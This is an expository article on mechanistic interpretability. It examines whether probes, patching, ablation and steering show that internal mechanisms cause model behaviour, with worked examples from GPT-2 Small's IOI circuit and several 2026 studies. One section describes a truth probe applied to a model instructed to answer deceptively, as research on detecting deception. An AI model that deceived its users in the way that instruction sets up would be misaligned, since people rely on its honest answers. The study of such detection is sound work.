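# Do the internal mechanisms found in AI models explain their behaviour?

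## What is claimed when a mechanism is said to cause a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose how to train a network, but not the computations that training produces. Researchers try to recover those computations afterwards. They record the network's *activations* (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input), change some of them, and describe what the network's parts seem to do. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

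Findings in this field often take the form "this part of the network causes that behaviour". The part may be a neuron, an attention head, a direction in the activations, or several parts that work in sequence. The behaviour is something the model outputs, such as one answer, a rate over many prompts, or a stretch of text. Such a sentence can mean at least four things, some much stronger than others, and people can easily cite an experiment that supports one as evidence for another. The differences are easiest to see in a worked example. The field's standard one is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task, in GPT-2 Small, an old language model.

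### From text to a chosen token

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next.

Every position in the text has a running vector, in GPT-2 Small a list of 768 numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place. Researchers call this vector the *residual stream*. The network has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its 12 attention heads and then through a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for its value between the two steps:

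$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP. A normalisation step complicates this sum slightly, because it rescales the stream before each component takes it as input. Several methods for assigning credit to parts of a transformer rely on this sum.

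Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector there and at each earlier position, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then combines *value* vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. To say that a head "attends to" a word means only that the weight on that word is large. An MLP works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate values are its neurons.

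After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one number per token, the token's *logit* $z_i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and a decoding rule picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities.

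The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on their *logit difference*, or margin, since $p_a / p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several measures and say they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. It is close to linear in the residual stream, and components that raise both logits equally cancel out. But the margin also grows when only the wrong answer's logit falls, and an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can cause this.

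### The IOI task

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has an obvious next word, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built prompts like this from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, and measured GPT-2 Small's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. The mean difference over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because much of the probability went to words other than the two names.

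The IOI task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 Small's accuracy on it at roughly 80%, with 79.7% in its own run. The lower figure may reflect a stricter count, in which the right name must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name. Whether GPT-2 Small can do IOI therefore depends on the measure used.

### What researchers do to the activations

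A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. It is usually linear, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, training fits $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For IOI, researchers could save the residual stream at the last word over many prompts and train a probe to predict which name appeared twice. The probe does not change what GPT-2 Small computes.

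*Direct logit attribution* uses the fact that the final vector is a sum. If a head adds the vector $c$ to the stream at the last word, its direct contribution to the logit difference is, up to normalisation,

$$c \cdot \left(W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}]\right)$$

A positive number means that the head's output favours "Mary" when it goes straight to the output matrix. The number leaves out the head's effects through later components, which can be nearly all of its effects if the head is in an early layer.

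*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation during a run, and the choice of replacement matters. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. This is simple but arbitrary, because later components may rely on the activation's average value as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that a head's average could still indicate that a name comes next but not which name. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt.

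*Activation patching* is the general technique of running the model on one prompt, saving an activation, and then running it on a closely matched prompt with the saved value in place of its own. Let $M$ be the measure (here the logit difference), $f(x)$ the normal run on prompt $x$, and $f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})$ the run in which component $S$ takes the saved value $\tilde{h}_S$. The effect of the patch is

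$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

Which components patching finds depends on how the two prompts differ. It finds components that carry the names if the second prompt changes only the names, and components that carry position if the second prompt swaps the names' places. It misses any component that responds to neither change, however much the task depends on that component.

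The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the answer, and patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one after both are corrupted does nothing. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one does nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back. A component may therefore contribute to the answer even if patching it in one direction has no effect. *Path patching* refines the method by letting the replaced value reach only one chosen target, so researchers can tell whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

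*Steering* adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ instead of swapping in a recorded value: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on prompts with some property minus the average on prompts without it. For IOI, $v$ might be the difference in average activation at the last word between prompts whose answer is the first name and prompts whose answer is the second. The test would be whether adding $v$ flips the answer.

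### The circuit from 2022

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI that follows three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard the name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class of heads | Number | Role in the example sentence |
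|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the last word, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
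| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the raising of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The search started at the logits and worked back towards the input. Path patching from each head to the logits identified a handful of heads in the last three layers with large direct effects, some positive and some negative. The next step was to find the heads that affect the attention of those heads, and so on.

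Besides their effect on the output, the evidence for the name movers includes what they attend to and what they copy. They put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and the more weight they put on a name, the more they add to its logit. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers do the reverse with similar regularity. It is unclear why a model would contain heads that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make GPT-2 Small less confident in its prediction, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

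The researchers found the backup name movers by accident. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Of the eight backup heads they then identified, some act like name movers even without the knockout, while others normally attend to both names equally, or to "John".

To test the whole circuit, they mean-ablated every head outside it, left the MLPs in place, and measured the logit difference again. The result differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, which means that the circuit recovered 87%. Such a percentage is a *faithfulness score*:

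$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{mean logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{mean logit difference of the full model}} \times 100$$

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, later found that this circuit's score varies greatly with the details of the ablation, so the 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. Faithfulness in this sense also differs from the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning, which is whether the steps a model writes out reflect how it reached its answer.

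### Four claims about "Mary"

Suppose someone says that a mechanism inside GPT-2 Small causes it to answer "Mary". That could mean any of the following.

1. The property is present: the residual stream at the last word contains the information that "John" came twice, in a form that a probe can read.
2. The component affects the output: replacing what a name mover writes changes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
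3. The circuit suffices for the output: with every other head ablated, the 26 heads still favour "Mary" by nearly as much as the whole model does.
4. The account explains the behaviour: GPT-2 Small favours "Mary" because some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and others copy the name that is left.

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the information affects its behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses. A probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property. Even if a probe found the repeated name every time, the name movers' attention might not depend on that information at all.

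A causal effect also doesn't show what a component represents. In Wang and colleagues' first checks, GPT-2 Small still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP except the one in the first layer. Everything downstream builds on the first layer, so removing its MLP probably damages the model in general. It would be odd to say that MLP finds indirect objects, even though its causal effect is real.

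Patching experiments and circuit tests use the word "sufficient" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" forward one position, and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's clean value in a corrupted run is sufficient to bring the answer back, but only because that value already includes the information the head copied. Similarly, restoring the clean outputs of the name movers would probably bring back much of the preference for "Mary", although the name movers alone cannot detect which name came twice. The test for a sufficient circuit is stricter. The circuit must produce the behaviour from the input onwards, while the components outside it carry no useful information about the names. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and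 that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

A circuit can pass that harder test and still not explain the behaviour, as the 2022 study shows. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and a few minor heads. The naive circuit's logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. This is probably partly because the naive circuit omits the two heads that push against "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover all of the performance when it misses half of the helpful components and all of the harmful ones. Two quite different lists of heads therefore reproduce the output, and the score alone can't be used to tell which list describes the computation.

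Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, to see whether the two still behaved alike. When they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the naive circuit did not. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made even the 26-head circuit differ from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. GPT-2 Small evidently does IOI partly with heads outside the circuit, or in ways that the seven classes do not capture.

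What would count in favour of the explanation itself is evidence about the information that passes between the heads, and correct predictions about new prompts. The study has some of both. On the first point, the researchers replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with values from altered prompts. When the altered prompts gave the wrong position for the repeated name, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99. When they gave the wrong position and the wrong name, it went to −3.16, so that GPT-2 Small favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The results fit a simple sum,

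$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the information about position is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is intact, random or inverted. The average error is 7% of the baseline. These heads, in other words, pass on mainly where the repeated name first stood and only secondarily which name it was. Neither a probe nor a faithfulness score would have shown that.

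If GPT-2 Small relies on detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors on new prompts in which both names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions "Mary" a second time before John hands over the drink, and the share of prompts on which the model wrongly preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence that mentioned "John" again instead, the share was 0.4%. This is a real but modest prediction. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without the circuit, and that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

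A larger gap is that the study left the MLPs out of the circuit and intervened almost entirely on attention heads. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer leaves GPT-2 Small unable to do the task, so they contribute something to the answer "Mary", but the three-step account doesn't describe what they contribute.

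## If a property can be read from the activations, does the model use it?

A model does not necessarily use a property that can be read from its activations. An accurate probe may have detected only a correlate of the property, or information that no later component uses. Probes can detect correlates because researchers train them on the correct answers, and training will pick up any pattern that predicts those answers.

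If the dangerous messages in a dataset are mostly longer than the harmless ones, a probe trained to detect danger can succeed by detecting length. Activations also encode the words of the prompt, and a probe with enough parameters can learn to compute the property from those words even if the model never does.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to find out how much a probe learns by itself. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict the labels. The model cannot have represented meaningless labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them, and its accuracy on the real property is then weaker evidence that the model represents that property. *Amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether the model uses a property. It removes the information that a probe relies on and measures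 how much the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the size of this change. It also cites later work on valid removal, which must take out all of the target property and leave unrelated information alone.

### A probe for medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model doing medical triage uses the information in its activations. They collected 400 short patient cases, of which physicians judged 144 hazardous (for example, an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction) and 256 benign. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, whether each case needed action. It flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and wrongly flagged 40 of the benign ones.

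The researchers also trained a linear probe at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the physicians' verdict from the average activation over the prompt. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is chance. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% from the 98.2% and describe the 53-point difference as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

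That number overstates the gap. Sensitivity depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous, and AUROC doesn't, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense. Measured by accuracy, the probe scored 96% and the replies 70%. The scoring of the replies also relied on a crude search for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed replies that told the care coordinator to contact the patient's provider. A better phrase list raised sensitivity to 72.9% and cut the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39.

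The probe may also have detected something other than hazards. Its AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer, where activations reflect little more than the words of the prompt, so it may have relied mostly on vocabulary. The hazardous and benign cases also came largely from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe therefore doesn't establish that Qwen represents hazards as such, though it may well do so.

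Basu and colleagues then tried to use internal signals to correct the replies. One of their four methods used a different model, Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built so that part of the computation passes through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can set by hand. Another method used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features, and hope that only a few are active at a time and that each corresponds to one concept. The table gives the best result for each method, except that the row for concepts shows the best setting that had a random control.

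| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 20 hazard concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85 corrected, 29 of 47 lost |
| Set 20 hazard features to their average on caught hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | No changes |
| Add a "caught minus missed" direction at layer 22, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
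| Add a "caught minus missed" direction at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | None at this strength |

The concept edits did no better than random ones. The best of the fixed settings turned the hazard concepts off, although one would expect turning them up to help. Setting each concept near the top of its range on caught hazards did only slightly better, correcting 19 misses but losing 24 detections. The edits probably did so poorly because the concepts contribute very little in this model, where 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01.

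The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, 3,695 were statistically associated with hazards, yet setting the top 20 changed no verdict in either direction, and doubling their values made no difference. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But replacing an activation with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction usually changes a model's output slightly, so an effect of exactly zero could also mean that the edit was never applied.

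The last two methods are nearly the same. Basu and colleagues call the layer 22 edit activation patching, but it adds a direction, which makes it a form of steering. They paired it with the *logit lens*, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers to see which words score highest there. Words such as "emergency" never came near the top, but at the last position of the prompt these scores concern only the first word of the reply.

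At strength 1, the layer 23 edit corrected five misses and lost five detections. A random direction did about the same, correcting seven and losing seven. At strength 5, the real direction corrected 10 more cases than it lost, while the random one lost 6 more than it corrected. The researchers ran out of compute for the random control at strength 10. The direction probably has some specific effect, but even the best edit left 76% of the misses uncorrected.

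Both edits used the average difference between hazards that Qwen caught and hazards that it missed, rather than the direction that the probe reads. Since about half of the "misses" were replies with unexpected wording, that difference may partly represent a style of wording. The experiments show that these edits seldom repair the replies, but not that Qwen doesn't use the information that the probe reads. That information could even be raising the score of a reply that catches the hazard, while another continuation still scores higher.

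### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues did intervene on a probe's own direction. They took a published probe that separates true statements from false ones and applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, under an instruction to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe's AUROC was 98%. With a sparse autoencoder, they could write the activation $h$ and the probe's score $w^\top h$ as sums over the same features:

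$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active it is. A feature contributes a lot to the score only if it is active and its direction lines up with the probe's.

The researchers ranked all 16,384 features twice, once by alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and once by how steeply the margin between "True" and "False" changes with $f_i$. The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, which is far more than chance but still a small minority. The researchers then removed groups of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream and counted how many answers flipped.

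Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still produced a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, with 12% of answers flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

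This looks like evidence that probes mostly detect properties the model doesn't use, but other results in the same paper suggest otherwise. The table compares groups of 16 features with removing the whole probe direction.

| What was removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
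| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the steepest effect on the margin | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole direction changes nearly a fifth of the answers, so the model does use some of what the probe reads. The second row is stronger evidence. Tiwari and colleagues chose those 16 features only for how well they reproduce the probe's score, counting both alignment and activity, and used no information about the model's answers. Removing them had almost the same effect as removing the entire direction. Judging features by the probe's weights alone fails here, as the researchers conclude, but the result is little evidence against probing in general.

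The direction may not represent truth. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. The model had originally answered "True" to 89% of the statements, so the features may only make that answer more likely. Removing them also lowered factual accuracy from 40% to 33%, so the edit did not make the model honest. The main experiments cover one layer of one model giving one-word answers, and they do not establish whether a truth probe would work the same way in a conversation.

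### Tokens that matter but are hard to read

Probes can also miss information that the model does use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what a vision transformer used. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and its final vector determines the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count between 1 and 10 black shapes, which it learned to do without errors.

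One experiment compared a model's runs on an image of two shapes, A and B, and an image of A alone. In the early layers, copying B's token into the one-shape run changed the count from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's token instead also changed the count from 1 to 2, although A is in the same place in both images and a token describing only A should have changed nothing. Copying A's token from the one-shape run into the two-shape run changed the count from 2 to 1. A's token must therefore carry information about the count for the whole image, even though linear probes recovered the count poorly from such tokens.

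In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. By the middle layers, probes could also read the count from the CLS token with similar accuracy, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang offer a tentative explanation. In the middle layers, attention moves information about the count from the shapes' tokens to the CLS token. Afterwards the shapes' tokens still contain the count, but nothing passes it on. (In the last layer this follows from the design, because the classifier takes only the CLS token as input.) Patching the CLS token in the middle layers fails because attention keeps adding information to it from unpatched tokens. So the early count in the CLS token may well contribute to the answer, but it isn't enough to determine it.

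How hard a property is to read depends on the probe. Huang and Chang trained each probe on one randomly chosen token per image, with only about 750 training images for ten possible counts, and a better probe might find more. But the information in the middle layers does seem incomplete. In an example with three shapes, restoring one shape's token raised the count from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Anyone who used probes to choose where to intervene on the shapes' tokens in this model would pick the final layers, where intervening has no effect.

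### Steering along a readable direction

Two studies of language models tested directions that can be read from the activations by steering along them, and mostly found no effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the *realization effect* from behavioural economics in *Representation Without Control*. People tend to take more risks while a loss is still open, as when a share has fallen but they haven't sold it, and fewer once they have settled the loss. Language models responded to this difference in the prompt but did not follow the human pattern. For example, they wagered more after larger settled losses.

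Walsh and Barkett computed a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, by subtracting the average activation on prompts with unsettled outcomes from the average on prompts with settled ones. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of 756 new pairs of prompts, and in 81% of 324 pairs that asked for a wager.

The direction didn't reliably predict the wager once the researchers controlled for the topic, the amount and other features of the prompts. With these controls, an increase of one standard deviation went with a wager 5 Swiss francs higher, on a scale up to 1,000, which was indistinguishable from zero. The difference was 84 francs without them. Steering also gave no clear evidence that the model uses the direction. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength, and the average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the researchers added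 the direction or subtracted it.

Walsh and Barkett think that Gemma represents whether an outcome is settled but does not use this when it chooses a wager. They argue that their steering didn't fail to change the wagers because it was too weak, since steering the other way should then have produced at least a reversal. This doesn't follow, because steering that is too weak would have no reliable effect in either direction. They also asked Gemma whether each outcome was realized or on paper, and steered it while it answered. The share of "realized" answers rose only from 14% to 20%, and fell to 12% when they steered the other way. This check had flaws, including duplicated instructions in some prompts. But if steering barely changes the answer to a question about the property, the fact that it didn't change wagers is weak evidence that wagers don't depend on the property. Gemma was also close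 to chance on the question without steering, so it may make little use of the property anywhere.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied when in training a readable direction starts to affect the output. The study used six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout their training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes reached an AUROC of at least 99% at every size. The models' answers improved much more slowly. The 12-billion-parameter model's answer scores started at an AUROC of 52%, near chance, and passed 90% only at the last snapshot.

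Steering along the probe's direction hardly ever worked. Xun compared it with steering along random directions of the same length and found no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training snapshot. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by the next snapshot. Chance alone would probably produce about two results this extreme in 48 comparisons.

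According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal. The evidence for early readability is strong, but the experiment never found a reliable causal effect, so there is no lag to measure. The results for Xun's two preregistered hypotheses about when control emerges were indeterminate, and a replication on another model family, OLMo-2, counts as weak under the study's own rules. The problem might be the direction used in the intervention. It is probably not the strength, because the effect stayed flat at every strength Xun tried. If a probe can read a property almost perfectly from a barely trained model, the property is probably easy to detect from the prompt's wording, and the probe may have found a direction for that wording.

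### Unused representation or poor direction?

Steering can fail because the model doesn't use the property, or because the researchers steered along the wrong direction. A probe finds a direction that separates the examples well, but the model may use the property in a form spread over several directions, and the probe's is only one of them.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, raise this point about their own results. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information. In the simplest, a model repeatedly chooses between two actions against an opponent who picks each action with a fixed probability. Linear probes recovered the opponent's probabilities more accurately than the models could state them. When the researchers steered the models towards a different opponent strategy, the models played more as they would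 against such an opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a word game called The Chameleon, steering did no better than chance. They attribute this to the steering direction, which they took from the model's word embeddings without training a probe. That direction was also bad at reading the secret word.

To get around the problem, they ran a test without any intervention. They took the probe's estimate $\hat{b}$ of the opponent's strategy and computed the action with the highest expected payoff,

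$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat{b}}\,[u(a, a')]$$

where $u(a, a')$ is the payoff when the model plays $a$ and the opponent plays $a'$. This action paid more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it captured 96.2% of the possible improvement. Whichever direction the model relies on, its activations at the moment of choice contain enough information for much better play.

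This is good evidence that the models use the information badly, but not that they ignore it. As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the visible record of the game instead of the activations. It predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did, since these are close to a tally of past moves. For harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium strategy, it stayed near chance, so there the activations do contain something the model has computed. The payoff comparison uses the opponent's probabilities, so it may show only that the models play badly given the visible record. They do so partly because they favour whichever action is labelled "A". The gap is also smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closes in games with two actions but returns in games with three.

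An intervention that doesn't depend on finding the right direction would give stronger evidence. The cleanest option is to swap a whole activation. Huang and Chang replaced entire tokens in the final layers and the count stayed the same, which a badly chosen direction could not explain. Removing a property so thoroughly that a newly trained probe can't find it is almost as good, provided that later layers don't make up for the loss.

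A null result from steering is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use a property if the same edit, at the same layer and strength, clearly changes another output that has to depend on that property. Walsh and Barkett's edit barely changed such an output. The null result should also hold across layers and positions, since patching the CLS token did nothing in the middle of the counting model but changed the answer near the end. And the behaviour should differ when the prompt itself changes the property, because otherwise the behaviour doesn't depend on the property in the first place. By these standards, the counting model gives the best evidence here of information that is present but unused, while the null results in the language model studies could more easily be due to a poor steering direction.

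### Representations chosen by their effects

Researchers can also select representations from the start by their effect on the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the causal effect of each activation on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

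Anthropic reports that these representations causally mediate its model Claude's performance on some tasks. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

Here Claude does seem to use what the lens reads, but this is partly because the lens selects representations for their effect on the output. The claim that one representation serves several tasks is more informative, because a representation that makes Claude likely to say "France" needn't also be the one it uses to find the capital. The blocking experiment also showed that fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space, so even a concept that the lens reads correctly may play no part in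 them.

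## Why can an internal quantity move while the answer stays the same?

When a model picks the higher-scoring of two answers, only the sign of the logit difference matters, so an intervention can change the difference a lot without changing the answer. Let $d$ be this difference, right answer minus wrong answer. If these are the only two options, the probability of the right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

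Suppose a component adds 4 logits to $d$. On a prompt where $d = 10$, removing the component leaves 6, so the probability of the right answer falls from 0.99995 to 0.9975 and the model still gives that answer. If $d = 3$, the same removal leaves −1, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.27, and the answer flips. The component contributes the same amount in both cases, but on the first prompt the rest of the network contributes 6 logits, which is enough to keep the right answer ahead.

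The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $d = 0$ and less than 0.00005 at $d = 10$. Researchers call the flat part at the top a ceiling and the flat part at the bottom a floor. If the model samples its answer instead of always giving the more likely one, the removal at $d = 10$ does raise the error rate, from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 400. A test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss this increase.

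The same holds for a rate over many prompts. If removing a component lowers every margin by $\delta$, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = -\,\big(\text{share of prompts with } 0 < d < \delta\big)$$

so the change depends as much on how many prompts start near zero as on the component. Real margins can be very large. In Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a median margin of 17.8 logits for the plus or minus signs in its mathematics, and an intervention that flipped many signs in other models flipped almost none there.

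*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a constant shift in the log-odds, so behaviour changes along the same S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. In its experiments with long contexts, the behaviour was near the ceiling at every steering strength.

### Which measures saturate

The table shows how four measures respond when $d$ falls by 4 from three different starting points.

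| Measure | From 10 to 6 | From 3 to −1 | From −6 to −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −0.002 | −1.26 | −4.00 |
| Probability of the right answer | −0.002 | −0.68 | −0.002 |
| Answer | Stays right | Right to wrong | Stays wrong |

The logit difference doesn't saturate, but the log-probability saturates when the probability is near 1, and the probability itself saturates near both 0 and 1. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses the threshold between a wrong answer and a right one.

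A threshold can also make a component look more important than it is. When many components contribute to an answer, measuring accuracy attributes the whole effect to whichever one pushes the score past the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda show a patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, while its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Which layer looks decisive therefore depends on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a finished circuit, because whether the model gets the question right is, in a sense, what researchers care about.

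Floors can also make an effect look specific to one task when it isn't. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed GPT-2 Small's attention heads one at a time. The model was right 99.5% of the time on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt, but it was never right on simple addition. Huang picked the five heads whose zeroing most reduced the log-probability of the right word in the copying task. On new prompts, zeroing one of these heads reduced it by an average of 0.41 nats (natural-log units), compared with 0.03 for random heads.

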